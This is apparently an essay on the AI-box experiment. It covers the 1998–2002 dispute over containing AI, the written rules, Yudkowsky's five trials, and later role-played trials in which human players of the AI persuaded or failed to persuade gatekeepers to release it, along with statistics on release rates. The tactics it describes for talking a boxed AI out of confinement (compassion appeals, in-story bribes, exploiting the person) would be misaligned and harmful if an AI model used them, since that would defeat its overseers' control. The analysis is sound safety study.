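# The AI-box experiment and what human role-play can show about superhuman persuasion

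## The dispute about boxed AI and the rules of the experiment

The AI-box experiment is a role-played conversation that tests whether people could keep a very capable AI confined. An "AI box" is any arrangement that keeps an AI from affecting the world except through one narrow channel, which in the experiment is text. One person, the AI player, plays the boxed AI. The other, the gatekeeper, can release the AI but begins the conversation determined not to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ran the first two trials, in March and July 2002, and played the AI in both.

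The dispute behind the trials predates them. In December 1998, in the thread *Singularity: AI Morality* on a futurist mailing list, Brian Atkins questioned the common view there that an AI would break out of any containment. Another member, Billy Brown, gave six reasons for that view. Some were technical: nobody had ever written perfectly secure software, and an AI would program better than its guards. The others involved people. Somebody has to talk to the AI to find out what it is like, and the AI could persuade that person to release it, offer a bribe, or give away useful programs with pieces of itself hidden inside. It could also plead in court or in the press that its owners were keeping a slave. Brown said he had thought of all this in fifteen minutes, and asked what a far greater intelligence would come up with. Atkins replied by suggesting that a company could contain its AI by keeping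 it in a locked room, cut off from every other computer, with very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it.

A year later Yudkowsky took Brown's side, with a qualification. In a December 1999 message in the thread *purpose of AIs*, he pictured himself guarding an isolated machine that had only a text terminal. He thought it "might be a fair fight" against an AI four times as smart as he was, but gave himself no chance against something much stronger. He also wrote that releasing the AI would be the correct thing to do, and that anyone prepared to reason with it would probably come to agree. His message therefore covers both an AI that alters a guard's will without the guard noticing and an AI that wins an honest argument, two kinds of persuasion that the later rules do not separate.

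By 2002 the dispute was familiar enough for Yudkowsky to write it up as a short dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), which he posted to a mailing list on 6 July. The first speaker proposes sealing the AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers until they are convinced that it is safe. The second replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would make its keepers want to release it. The first speaker insists that he can always just say no. The second then proposes testing this in a private chat of at least two hours, with $10 going to the gatekeeper if the AI stays in. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that the first real trial began in much the same way, after he had heard the same objection many times.

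Michael Wiik, a member of the list, called the idea ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky answered the next day that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything a transhuman AI might say that would move them, and that the experiment was meant to show them wrong. In the 2008 essay, he explained what he saw as their mistake. A person who cannot think of a convincing argument has run a mental search that has so far found nothing. He is right that this is poor evidence against the existence of such an argument, but it also gives no reason to believe that one exists.

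### The written rules

Yudkowsky wrote the rules after the second trial and published them with the dialogue. In them he names two claims, both of which he calls very strong. One is that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The other is sceptics' claim that they "can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade" them once they have made up their minds. He meant the restrictions on the AI player to fit the first claim and those on the gatekeeper to fit the second.

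The AI player may offer the gatekeeper anything within the story, such as a cure for cancer, but may not offer real rewards, such as $100 after the game, or make real threats, such as sending hired thugs. The only real money is the stake, which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box. Within these limits, the AI player may use any means of persuasion, honest or dishonest, since a real gatekeeper could not know whether a boxed AI was telling the truth.

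A release counts only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides on it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. A gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a nanotechnology machine or grants a limited internet connection has not yet lost, even though a real AI could exploit either concession.

The gatekeeper's main duty is to keep talking. The players agree on a minimum time beforehand, and Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours because typing is slow. Until that time is up, the gatekeeper may not ignore the screen or declare that the hardware will be destroyed if the AI asks to be freed. The gatekeeper also may not stall by making demands that nobody can act out. If the gatekeeper insists on a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one, and both must treat it as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

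Within those limits, the gatekeeper may resist with good or bad logic, refuse outright, or step out of character. This freedom matters because the AI player otherwise controls so much of the story, including whether a cure the AI offers works, what an inspection of the source code finds and how the builders made the system. The gatekeeper cannot reply that the cure killed the patients, but can say that none of this makes any difference and keep refusing.

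The gatekeeper also decides any dispute over the rules. When Wiik asked what would stop an AI player from lying about accepting them, Yudkowsky pointed out that a release counts only when the gatekeeper announces it. The AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and he added that obtaining such consent "shows something in itself". This protects the gatekeeper from the AI player, but it does not protect outsiders if both players agree to bend the rules.

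The players publish only the outcome unless both agree to release more. Yudkowsky told another member of the list that this was mainly to stop readers from looking through a transcript and concluding that they would have held out.

The rules make the AI player's task easier in some ways and harder in others than a real boxed AI's would be. The AI player has to persuade only one gatekeeper, who has full authority to release it and may not leave early or consult a friend, whereas a real facility could require several people to agree. But a real AI might have far longer than an evening, and it could offer real bribes and use the technical tricks that the rules exclude. Where security is lax, it might need to persuade nobody more senior than a night janitor with a mobile phone, an example Yudkowsky gives. He also listed variants that he had no time to run, including one with a committee of gatekeepers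 and one in which the AI can also win by planting a Trojan horse, as judged by a third party. The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was.

These rules did not bind the players in the first two trials, who had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky writes that he followed the AI player's restrictions voluntarily and wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's. The two results that made the experiment known, in which the gatekeeper released the AI, therefore came from a game with fewer agreed rules than the written version. Later players adopted the written rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account from 2024, summarises nearly the same rules, except that the gatekeeper wins automatically after two hours. In 2002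 the conversation could continue as long as the AI player kept the gatekeeper interested.

### Four claims, and what each would need

The trials bear on four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A human AI player has at least once persuaded a resolved gatekeeper to agree to a release.
2. Skilled human players can do this often.
3. A superhuman system could do it.
4. Boxing therefore fails as a way to keep advanced AI safe.

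One genuine case of a human player talking their way out of the box is enough to prove that it can happen. William James gave the classic illustration of this reasoning in his *1896 Society for Psychical Research President's Address*, where he said that a single white crow is enough to overturn the law that all crows are black. But a single case settles the matter only if it is what it seems to be, and James's own example shows the risk. His white crow was a medium, Mrs. Piper, who he believed showed knowledge in her trances that she could not have gained through her senses.

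Even a genuine release refutes only the claim that nobody could be persuaded, so each new sceptic can still say "I could not be". *Shut up and do the impossible!* records that Yudkowsky's second gatekeeper knew about the first release before he played and told Yudkowsky that it "doesn't constitute a proof", which was a fair point as far as he himself was concerned.

Estimating how often skilled players succeed is a different matter, because it requires a known number of attempts. If a patient comes out in a rash after taking a new medicine, the doctor's report may show that the medicine can cause rashes. It cannot show whether one patient in ten gets them or one in ten thousand, because nobody has counted the people who took the medicine and stayed well. *Normative Application of Xiyanping Injection*, a review of case reports about harm from one injected drug, could describe the cases but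 not compare risks, because the number of users was unknown. Nayak (2010) notes in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication* that detecting an event rarer than one patient in 1,000 would require a study of more than 3,000 people.

The missing number for the AI box is the count of trials that ended without a release. The 2002 page suggests that players announce each trial and its stake on a public forum in advance, which would partly solve this problem. If everyone did so, failures would be as visible as successes, but the resulting release rate would still apply only to the sort of people who play. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who actually advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. This made the demonstration more pointed, but it also made the sample unrepresentative.

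A reported release may also be weaker or stronger evidence depending on what else could have produced it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if one hypothesis is true than if a rival is. So8res, in *Likelihood ratio*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains it with a murder mystery. The killer used a knife. If Professor Plum were the killer, there would be a 25% chance of a knife; if Mrs. White were, a 5% chance. The ratio is 25/5 = 5, so the knife favours Plum over White by a factor of five. It does not follow that Plum did it. The ratio has to be combined with how plausible each suspect was beforehand:

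odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If White had started out ten times as likely as Plum, the odds on Plum go from 1:10 to 5:10, and White is still more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, the measure is attractive because two people with opposite starting opinions can still agree on how strongly a piece of evidence points. In an AI-box trial, the rival hypotheses might be that the gatekeeper gave way to something that would also move a real guard, or for a reason that exists only in a game. If the announcement is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1, and the announcement, however startling, cannot help anyone choose between them.

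Yudkowsky writes on the rules page that, although he sometimes calls the AI box an experiment or a simulation, it produces "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. In medicine, anecdotal evidence has often been better than none. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports served as evidence in 71% of the withdrawals it examined, although the share has dropped to 35% since 2000. But a medical case report normally describes the patient, the dose and the course of the illness, while a report of a trial under the 2002 rules gives only the outcome.

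The claim about superhuman systems requires a further inference, from what a person managed to what a more capable mind could manage. Yudkowsky told the list member Anders Sandberg, who was thinking of trying the scenario with his gaming group, that the experiment, unlike ordinary role-play, need not give both sides a chance. If the AI's side had proved hopeless, he said, that would have been a fair answer to the question. But that answer would have applied only to human players, and someone who believed in superhuman persuasion could have dismissed it because no human player is superhuman. A release can therefore raise confidence in the claim about superhuman systems much more than a refusal can lower it.

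A box can fail even if the AI persuades nobody. Colin Hales made a version of this point to Yudkowsky in July 2002, saying that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected others to keep proposing bigger boxes, such as a whole sealed laboratory. He treated the human as the decisive weak point, since none of these designs would matter if humans could not keep the AI in.

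His side now emphasises a different argument. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still holds that a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but says that people often mistake this for the main argument. The more general argument is that an AI sealed off completely, say under a dozen metres of concrete, is safe but useless. If the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and is meant to produce technology through her that no human could invent, she must carry out steps that she does not understand. She is then acting for the AI, whether or not it ever persuaded her to do anything she had resolved against. The page adds that developers now routinely connect their systems to the internet anyway. If the argument about usefulness is right, boxing would be a poor plan even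 if every gatekeeper in the experiments had refused to release the AI.

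## Yudkowsky's five trials and what is on record about them

Yudkowsky played the AI in five trials between 2002 and 2008, and three of the five gatekeepers released him. No transcripts are public. Outsiders know about the conversations only from short statements the players made on a mailing list in 2002, in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and in forum comments. Much less is on record about the last three trials than about the first two.

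| Trial | Gatekeeper | Date | Real money at stake | Outcome | Who reported the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $10 if not released | Release | Yudkowsky and the gatekeeper |
| 2 | David McFadzean | July 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $20 if not released | Release | Yudkowsky and the gatekeeper |
| 3 | Probably Carl Shulman | Between July 2002 and 2008 | Gatekeeper pays, apparently thousands of dollars, for a release | Release | Yudkowsky and the gatekeeper |
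| 4 | Russell Wallace | Between July 2002 and 2008 | As in trial 3 | No release | Yudkowsky and the gatekeeper |
| 5 | Probably D. Alex | Between July 2002 and 2008 | As in trial 3 | No release | Yudkowsky |

### The two trials of 2002

On the rules page, Yudkowsky names Nathan Russell as the gatekeeper in the first trial and gives the date and the $10 stake. Six years later, in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described how the bet came about. The gatekeeper, whom he does not name there, had raised the usual objection that he could hardly imagine being persuaded. Yudkowsky offered the bet on condition of secrecy, although he called a win "perhaps unlikely".

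David McFadzean, who remained unconvinced after the first release, played for $20 in the first week of July 2002. Before offering a bet, Yudkowsky asked whether he believed that even a transhuman AI could not persuade him. By Yudkowsky's account, McFadzean thought about this seriously and answered that he could not imagine anything such an AI could say that would get him to release it. This was the position Yudkowsky wanted to test, and he did not say that the people who later played for large sums held it.

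The second trial lasted about four hours, longer than people often assume. On 8 July Hal Finney, the cryptographer who had proposed questioning gatekeepers in public beforehand, wrote that he would never have believed two hours of conversation could change the mind of someone who seemed firmly committed. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the conversation with McFadzean had run well past two hours. The gatekeeper was required to listen only for the first two. McFadzean could have left then with his $20, but he stayed for about two more. A real guard with orders to end every conversation after two hours would have missed the second half, so this release may be better evidence of the danger of continuing to listen than of what an AI could achieve in a fixed time. *AI-Box Experiment*, an amateur web page that retells the whole series, mistakenly describes the two-hour minimum as a time limit.

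Both gatekeepers also wrote to the list. In his announcement of 6 July, Yudkowsky linked to four list messages about the first trial and three about the second. For each release, *AI-Box Experiment* cites one message by Yudkowsky and one reply under the gatekeeper's own name. The page labels these messages "chatlogs", but they are not transcripts of the trials. A few days after the announcement, a list member asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused, and added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password", a root password being one that gives full control of a computer.

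A gatekeeper's own message makes it much less likely that Yudkowsky invented a release, but it does not explain why the gatekeeper gave way. Finney immediately noted that the gatekeepers had said they were firmly committed, and asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest public questioning the next time he set up a trial, but he mentions none in his account of the later trials.

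### Three trials for larger sums

In one paragraph near the end of *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky writes that he played three more trials, which he never got around to adding to the rules page. People had started to offer him thousands of dollars, for example $5,000 if he could talk his way out. They did not seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them, and he thought they were just curious, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played. He won the first trial and lost the next two.

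Yudkowsky gives no names, dates or exact stakes for these three trials. *AI-Box Experiment* places the offers in 2004 and 2005 and the end of the series in 2005, but the only source it cites for this is Yudkowsky's essay, which contains neither date. It is only certain that the trials took place after the July 2002 rules page and before the essay.

The full set of names depends on a comment on LessWrong, which lists the later gatekeepers in order as Carl Shulman, Russell Wallace and D. Alex. Two of the three entries have some support. In the same discussion, another commenter compares Wallace and D. Alex with himself. In another exchange with Yudkowsky, a commenter writes that he was "the 1 success out of 3, preceding the two losses". If the list is right, this commenter is Shulman. He says he intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He also says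 he still favours boxing where it makes sense, even though he released the AI.

Wallace confirmed his part under his own name in the comments beneath Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that he had taken the question of release seriously throughout the trial but was never on the verge of agreeing to it. He would not discuss specifics, but he said that Yudkowsky had used no cheap tricks and that both of them had followed the letter and the spirit of the rules. One reader asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky had not invented Wallace. Wallace pointed out that he had not let the AI out. A hoaxer would have had more reason to invent a gatekeeper who did. The evidence for D. Alex is the list and the comparison by the third gatekeeper, who also took D. Alex to be one of the two who refused.

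In the later trials, the gatekeeper paid if he released the AI, and Yudkowsky mentions no payment for refusing. In 2002, Yudkowsky had paid gatekeepers $10 or $20 for refusing, and a gatekeeper who released the AI neither gained nor lost money. Releasing the AI now cost the gatekeeper perhaps $5,000, five hundred times the $10 forgone in 2002. This is consistent with the third gatekeeper's recollection that the stakes were more than a hundred times larger than before. Yudkowsky's incentive also grew, since success had saved him only a few dollars in 2002 and could now earn him thousands. This arrangement departed from his published rules, under which the only real money is what the AI player pays after a refusal.

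The third gatekeeper leaned toward the view that Yudkowsky's method worked until the gatekeeper had something to lose, and he suspected that Wallace and D. Alex had cared more about the money than he did. But Wallace said that he was too absorbed during the trial to think about the money at all.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped, and his one hint

Yudkowsky ended the series after his second loss. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He says he made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and that the losing and the desperation wrecked him for that day and the next.

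In a comment beneath the essay, he gave as a further reason that going all-out against another person meant practising abilities he did not think he should practise. He also admitted to a private motive for the first trial. He believed he had a talent for persuasion that his ethics kept him from using, and he wanted to know whether he was really giving something up or just overestimating himself. He therefore had a personal reason to want a particular result.

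Yudkowsky kept some confidence. In a later forum discussion he proposed a harsher game, in which the gatekeeper may end the conversation at any moment by declaring the AI destroyed. He had never played it, but he thought he had a decent chance of beating a gatekeeper who believed in boxing, if anyone offered stakes huge enough to make him play again. The third gatekeeper replied that he would bet against Yudkowsky whenever the gatekeeper had a real motive outside the game to win.

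Yudkowsky has given one hint about his method. Users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and start-up founders, noticed that he read the site and voted a topic addressed to him onto the front page. He replied that there was "no super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way". In the essay he adds that he did not bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment. He also dismisses two popular guesses, that he threatened to destroy the world once he got out or offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars, because a gatekeeper would probably keep saying no.

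If Yudkowsky's hint is true, he had no single method that works on everyone, as his remark about a root password had suggested he might. Nominull, a commenter on the essay, had already argued against such a method on the grounds that someone who could make people do whatever he wanted would never have to worry about finding donors for his institute. Yudkowsky objected that this assumed he had no ethics. His two losses are better evidence than either argument, since they show that whatever he did failed to persuade at least two people. The hint, the four hours spent on McFadzean and the losses are all consistent with a long effort tailored to one particular person. But outsiders have only Yudkowsky's word for the hint, supported in one trial by Wallace, a gatekeeper who refused to let the AI out.

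### What five trials can show about a rate

Yudkowsky probably ran only five trials, so we can calculate a release rate. He reported two losses that he could have kept quiet about. One LessWrong commenter also argued that the series was better evidence than ordinary anecdotes because people knew about the experiment before the results. But the losses took a long time to reach readers. A commenter beneath *Shut up and do the impossible!* wrote that he had known only of the successes. Halfway through reading, he had decided to bet $2,000 against $100 that Yudkowsky could not persuade him, and he became even more sceptical when he learned of the failures.

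Three releases in five is a rate of 60%, but so few trials leave the underlying rate wide open. Suppose that each gatekeeper has the same chance *p* of releasing the AI, independently of the others. The chance of at least three releases in five is then

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The chance of three or more releases falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 15%, and the chance of three or fewer falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 95%. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of rates at which the result would not be too surprising, therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%. A player who succeeds once in six attempts and one who succeeds nine times in ten could both have produced this record.

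The formula also assumes that Yudkowsky had settled on five trials in advance, but he stopped because he was losing. This makes little difference to the interval. If he had planned from the start to stop at the second loss, the lower end would rise to about 19% and the upper end would not change. The assumption of a single rate for everyone is harder to defend. Committed sceptics played the first two trials for small sums and curious people played the rest for large ones, so 60% may be an average of two quite different rates. And since Yudkowsky played the AI every time, the interval applies to him and not to skilled persuaders in general.

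Yudkowsky won both of his low-stakes trials and one of his three high-stakes trials, but five trials are too few to show whether the stakes made a difference. If they made none, the two refusals would both fall among the high-stakes trials with probability 0.3, because that happens in three of the ten ways to place two refusals among five trials. Researchers commonly ask for a probability of 0.05 or less before they treat a pattern as more than chance. Five trials divided in this way could not have met that standard whatever the outcome, because even a perfect split, with two releases at low stakes and three refusals at high stakes, has a probability of 0.1.

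The order of the trials fits the results even better than the stakes do, since all three releases came before both refusals. A random ordering would produce that sequence one time in ten. Later gatekeepers may have been better prepared, or Yudkowsky may have chosen his opponents less carefully once people were offering him money. Because the small-stakes trials all came first, nobody can separate the effect of money from the effect of time.

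The LessWrong commenter who defended the series as more than anecdote also argued that five trials are enough to make the result statistically significant if a sceptic thinks a human AI player would get out only 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right. With *p* = 0.01, the formula above gives about one chance in 100,000 of three or more releases. Anyone who held the 1% view in 2002 and accepts the reports as true should give it up, at least for the kind of people who agreed to play against Yudkowsky.

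But the calculation rules out only luck. It compares a 1% release rate with higher ones and doesn't show why the rate is high. Arguments that would also move a real guard could produce a 60% rate, and so could reasons that exist only in a game. Either explanation makes exactly three releases in five trials about 35,000 times as probable as a 1% rate does, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. More secret trials of the same kind would narrow the interval around Yudkowsky's release rate but wouldn't help anyone choose between the explanations.

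## Later trials by other players

At least eight people besides Yudkowsky have played the AI, and five of them reportedly persuaded a gatekeeper to release them at least once. If even one of these reports is genuine, the claim that a human player can persuade a determined gatekeeper no longer depends on Yudkowsky's talent or honesty. The reports are much less useful for estimating how often this happens.

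Nobody keeps a register of trials. The record consists mostly of forum posts on LessWrong, and many omit the stake, the length or even the gatekeeper's name. A dash in the table means the detail is unknown.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Rules | Money | Length | Outcome | Public transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably by July 2002 | Justin Corwin (26 trials) | People he approached | No time limit | — | — | Many releases, some refusals | — |
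| January 2012 (*AI Box Log*) | — | — | — | — | — | — | Yes, judging by the title |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | A LessWrong user | Probably Yudkowsky's | — | — | No release | No |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Probably Yudkowsky's | — | — | No release | — |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Tuxedage's | — | — | Release | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Tuxedage's, but the gatekeeper decides the facts | $300 to play, $750 on a release | 2 h 30 min | No release | No |
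| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Tuxedage's | As with Alexei | 5 h | No release | No |
| By July 2014 | Khoth | — | — | — | — | Release, on a technicality | Yes |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Tuxedage's | None mentioned | 2 h 32 min | Release | Yes, partly reconstructed |
| After September 2013 | Unnamed | Anonymous | Yudkowsky's | — | 2 h 20 min | No release | No |
| September 2022 | Double | DaemonicSigil | Adapted, no stake | None | AI player gave up | No release | — |
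| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | Yudkowsky's, slightly changed | None | About 4 h | Release | No |
| October 2025 | A language model | — | — | — | — | — | Yes |

Corwin's series is by far the largest, and one of the worst documented. LessWrong's topic page *AI Boxing (Containment)* records that he ran 26 trials with no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. It says only that Corwin and Yudkowsky both got out on "many—but not all—occasions". Corwin's report appears to be a mailing-list message from July 2002, the month of Yudkowsky's second trial. Corwin's gatekeepers may have been more like ordinary people than the confident volunteers who came later, but they may also have had no firm resolve to overcome. Without a time limit, it is also hard to say when a refusal became final.

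The same topic page lists *AI Box Log*, posted by the user Dorikka on 27 January 2012. Only the 2025 entry involved a language model. Its instructions describe a recreation of the AI-box experiment and give the model the goal of speeding up the deployment of AI. In its first recorded reasoning, the model identified the set-up as role-play and picked out the goal it was meant to adopt. This shows that a language model playing the AI can also know that the box is not real.

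### Tuxedage's rules and his release by SoundLogic

Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, first played the AI in January 2013 and lost, although the gatekeeper found the experience emotionally wrecking and did not expect to play again soon. Tuxedage won his next two trials, which he describes in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He played the gatekeeper in one, after wondering aloud whether he could convince the AI to stay in the box. In the other, he played the AI, and the gatekeeper, SoundLogic, released him.

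He wrote new rules for the trial with SoundLogic. He complained that Yudkowsky's version let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other sites during the conversation. His rules forbid both. Under them, the AI also wins if the gatekeeper leaves before the minimum time is up. The AI cannot lose before then unless its player concedes, and the conversation can go on as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.

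Requiring the gatekeeper's full attention helps the AI player, and the rule about walking out changes what counts as a win. Yudkowsky's rules count only a voluntary release, while Tuxedage's also give the AI player a win if the gatekeeper finds the conversation unbearable and closes the window, even though a real AI would still be in its box. SoundLogic chose to release the AI, so this difference does not affect that result, but it would affect any count that combined games played under the two sets of rules.

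SoundLogic had volunteered because of "a glaring hole in my knowledge" about what kind of argument might work. Another user read the logs and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. When readers asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic was uncertain at first and said it would be more interesting to ask again in a week or so. SoundLogic later answered, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." SoundLogic added that the willingness to do so had lasted quite a while and was not a momentary lapse, and described it as a phase that Tuxedage had induced.

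This is some of the most informative testimony from any gatekeeper. On reflection, SoundLogic no longer agreed, so the original agreement did not come simply from a sound argument that a sceptic had failed to think of. A real release might be irreversible, which would make a guard's later regret useless, but SoundLogic's change of mind suggests that a compulsory delay might have prevented the release. A trial cannot test such a delay properly, because the AI player is allowed to declare that the delay has passed.

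### Two refusals that impressed the gatekeepers

The release brought Tuxedage more challenges than he wanted. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, he says he accepted the two highest bidders to find out whether he had won by skill or luck, and he lost to both.

One gatekeeper, Alexei, had called the earlier releases "weak sauce" and written "It's not that hard to say no!" He paid $300 to play. Releasing the AI would have raised the price to $750, apparently including the fee, with the winnings going to Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alexei had a week and a half to prepare, and began to worry about how much of the story the AI player controlled. If the backstory said that the builders had taken almost impossible care over safety, he might feel compelled to release the AI. He and the AI player therefore agreed that the gatekeeper would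 decide the facts of the imagined world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed confined, Alexei could reply that nobody died in this world.

They exchanged about 13,000 words in two and a half hours before Alexei had to leave for another commitment, without having released the AI. Tuxedage thought more time might have changed the result and decided to make sure future gatekeepers had at least four hours free. He also blamed himself for misreading Alexei, whom he knew slightly. Knowing Alexei had helped him prepare, but it had also made his methods more familiar to Alexei.

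The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours and 17,000 words under the unmodified Tuxedage rules. The gatekeeper had studied the advice in Tuxedage's earlier posts, guessed that he relied on prepared scripts, and misled him until about halfway through. Alexei read the logs and confirmed that the trial took place and followed the rules.

Both gatekeepers won, but afterwards they rated the AI player's chances much higher. Alexei had put his chance of losing at 2%. After the trial, he said he had come close to losing about twice, was convinced he would have lost under the original rules, and gave Tuxedage an 80% chance of beating the average person. The anonymous gatekeeper had given the AI player less than a 1% chance of winning the trial, and afterwards put its chance against the average person at 90%.

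These revised figures deserve less weight than the results. Tuxedage had given himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei, before the rules changed, and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper. If both forecasts had been right and the trials independent, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both (0.10 × 0.15). The gatekeepers' forecasts before play fitted what happened. Their later forecasts were based on a feeling that they had nearly given in, which may be accurate but was never tested. Those forecasts also concern average people rather than people who pay $300 to play. Tuxedage wondered whether he had impressed his gatekeepers only because people like to think well of what they have paid for.

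### pinkgothic's public session

The 2015 release is unusual because outsiders can read most of the conversation. The AI player, pinkgothic, was a hobbyist who improvised fiction with others in online chat and did not identify as part of the LessWrong community. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had role-played with pinkgothic for several years and put his chance of losing at 0%. pinkgothic also expected Tarwedge to win, but prepared for the part by taking a lamp, cushions and a bottle of Coke into a closet and playing from there.

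Before starting, pinkgothic and Tarwedge agreed that Tarwedge would play the head of the project that had built the AI, with competent staff who trusted his judgement completely. In the scenario, nobody knew whether the AI was friendly. For about two hours Tarwedge controlled the pace with questions and tasks, partly to use up time. pinkgothic, playing the AI, kept appealing to his compassion, arguing that confinement was cruel. Tarwedge said afterwards that he became wrapped up in the conversation once he had let it turn to the AI's release.

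The timing makes it unclear whether the release should count. pinkgothic had announced at the start that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18, two and a half hours later. Tarwedge released it after two hours and 32 minutes, and admitted that he had not thought to check the clock. He had already won by the announced terms, but the Tuxedage rules, which the players had also adopted, allowed the trial to continue while he kept talking. A LessWrong member who was a colleague of pinkgothic's reviewed the session and accepted it as a win for the AI, but thought the agreed backstory might have made Tarwedge trust the AI's builders too much. The two players reconstructed part of the log from memory, because Tarwedge's computer had restarted during the conversation and pinkgothic had not been recording.

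Tarwedge raised his estimate of the chance that a real boxed AI would persuade him from 25% to 90%, and gave pinkgothic a 75% chance of persuading the average person. pinkgothic felt like a fraud for several days and concluded that the result owed more to chance than to skill. Because pinkgothic was a first-time player with no reputation to intimidate anyone, the win makes it less likely that winning requires a rare gift. But Tarwedge was an experienced role-player, and pinkgothic was a friend who knew how compassionate he was. A stranger might have had a harder time persuading him, and so might pinkgothic against someone less used to staying in character.

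### datawitch and Ra

The players in the 2024 trial knew each other even better, because they lived together. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch at first dismissed Ra's proposal to play because losing seemed impossible. datawitch planned to refuse whatever Ra said, even after conceding that an argument was right if necessary. The two sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text.

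Datawitch and Ra did not play for money. The customary $20 meant nothing to datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, and Ra could not have afforded a sum large enough to matter. They did not announce the trial publicly, but datawitch told a few friends and agreed beforehand to publish the result. After about four hours, datawitch typed that the AI was released, then put their head down on the desk and stayed there until Ra knocked on the door.

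Unlike SoundLogic, datawitch expects that the same approach would work a second time, and faster, and believes the weakness Ra exploited is at least common. datawitch also came to think that other people could exploit it and that it was worth learning to resist. The trial did not change datawitch's earlier belief that a real superintelligence could get out of the box, but it did change datawitch's confidence in holding out against another person.

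The conversation included things datawitch would not want on a public forum, and datawitch thinks it would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Ra and datawitch lived together, which probably made it easier for Ra to find the right approach. datawitch argues that a real AI might have the same advantage if it could read a person's old chat logs, but a boxed AI would lack the shared home and friendship that Ra also had.

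Of all the recorded games that ended in release, including Yudkowsky's, only three have a known length: McFadzean's, Tarwedge's and datawitch's. All three releases came after the agreed time had run out, so the gatekeepers could have won by leaving on time. Long conversations do not always end in release, though. The anonymous gatekeeper talked for five hours without releasing the AI.

### Whether these trials are replications

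Later players could not replicate Yudkowsky's trials because he has never disclosed what he did as the AI player. They could copy only the general arrangement, and they changed much of it.

Money is one example. Yudkowsky offered to pay his first gatekeepers for holding out. Tuxedage's gatekeepers paid him to play and would have paid more if they had released him. But Alexei's extra payment would have gone to MIRI, which he may have been glad to support, so it may have deterred him less than another payment of the same size. The other two trials described at length here, pinkgothic's and datawitch's, apparently had no money at stake.

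The gatekeepers also held different beliefs. Before play, Alexei gave a real boxed AI a 99% chance of getting past him, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave it 50%. Tarwedge, at 25%, was closest to the sceptics Yudkowsky had in mind. Most of the later gatekeepers were sure only that no human could get past them. Tuxedage admitted he was not sure he had changed anything, because his opponents already accepted that a real AI might win.

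This variety makes it more credible that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to release the AI. Releases recurred with different AI players, under different rules and among people with different ties to Yudkowsky, so his fame or something unusual about his gatekeepers cannot explain them all. But because the conditions varied together, nobody can tell which one mattered. For example, SoundLogic released Tuxedage and Alexei did not, but Alexei also played under different rules, had an appointment to keep and knew his opponent somewhat.

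Byzantine Laser started a thread called *The AI Box Experiment* on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game. One contributor to the thread treated Corwin's trials as a successful "sequel" to Yudkowsky's, and later wrote that someone ought to do the experiment properly and publish it, with sensitive passages removed from the transcripts if necessary, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. A proper replication would also need to set the rules and choose the gatekeepers in advance.

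### Why nobody can calculate a release rate

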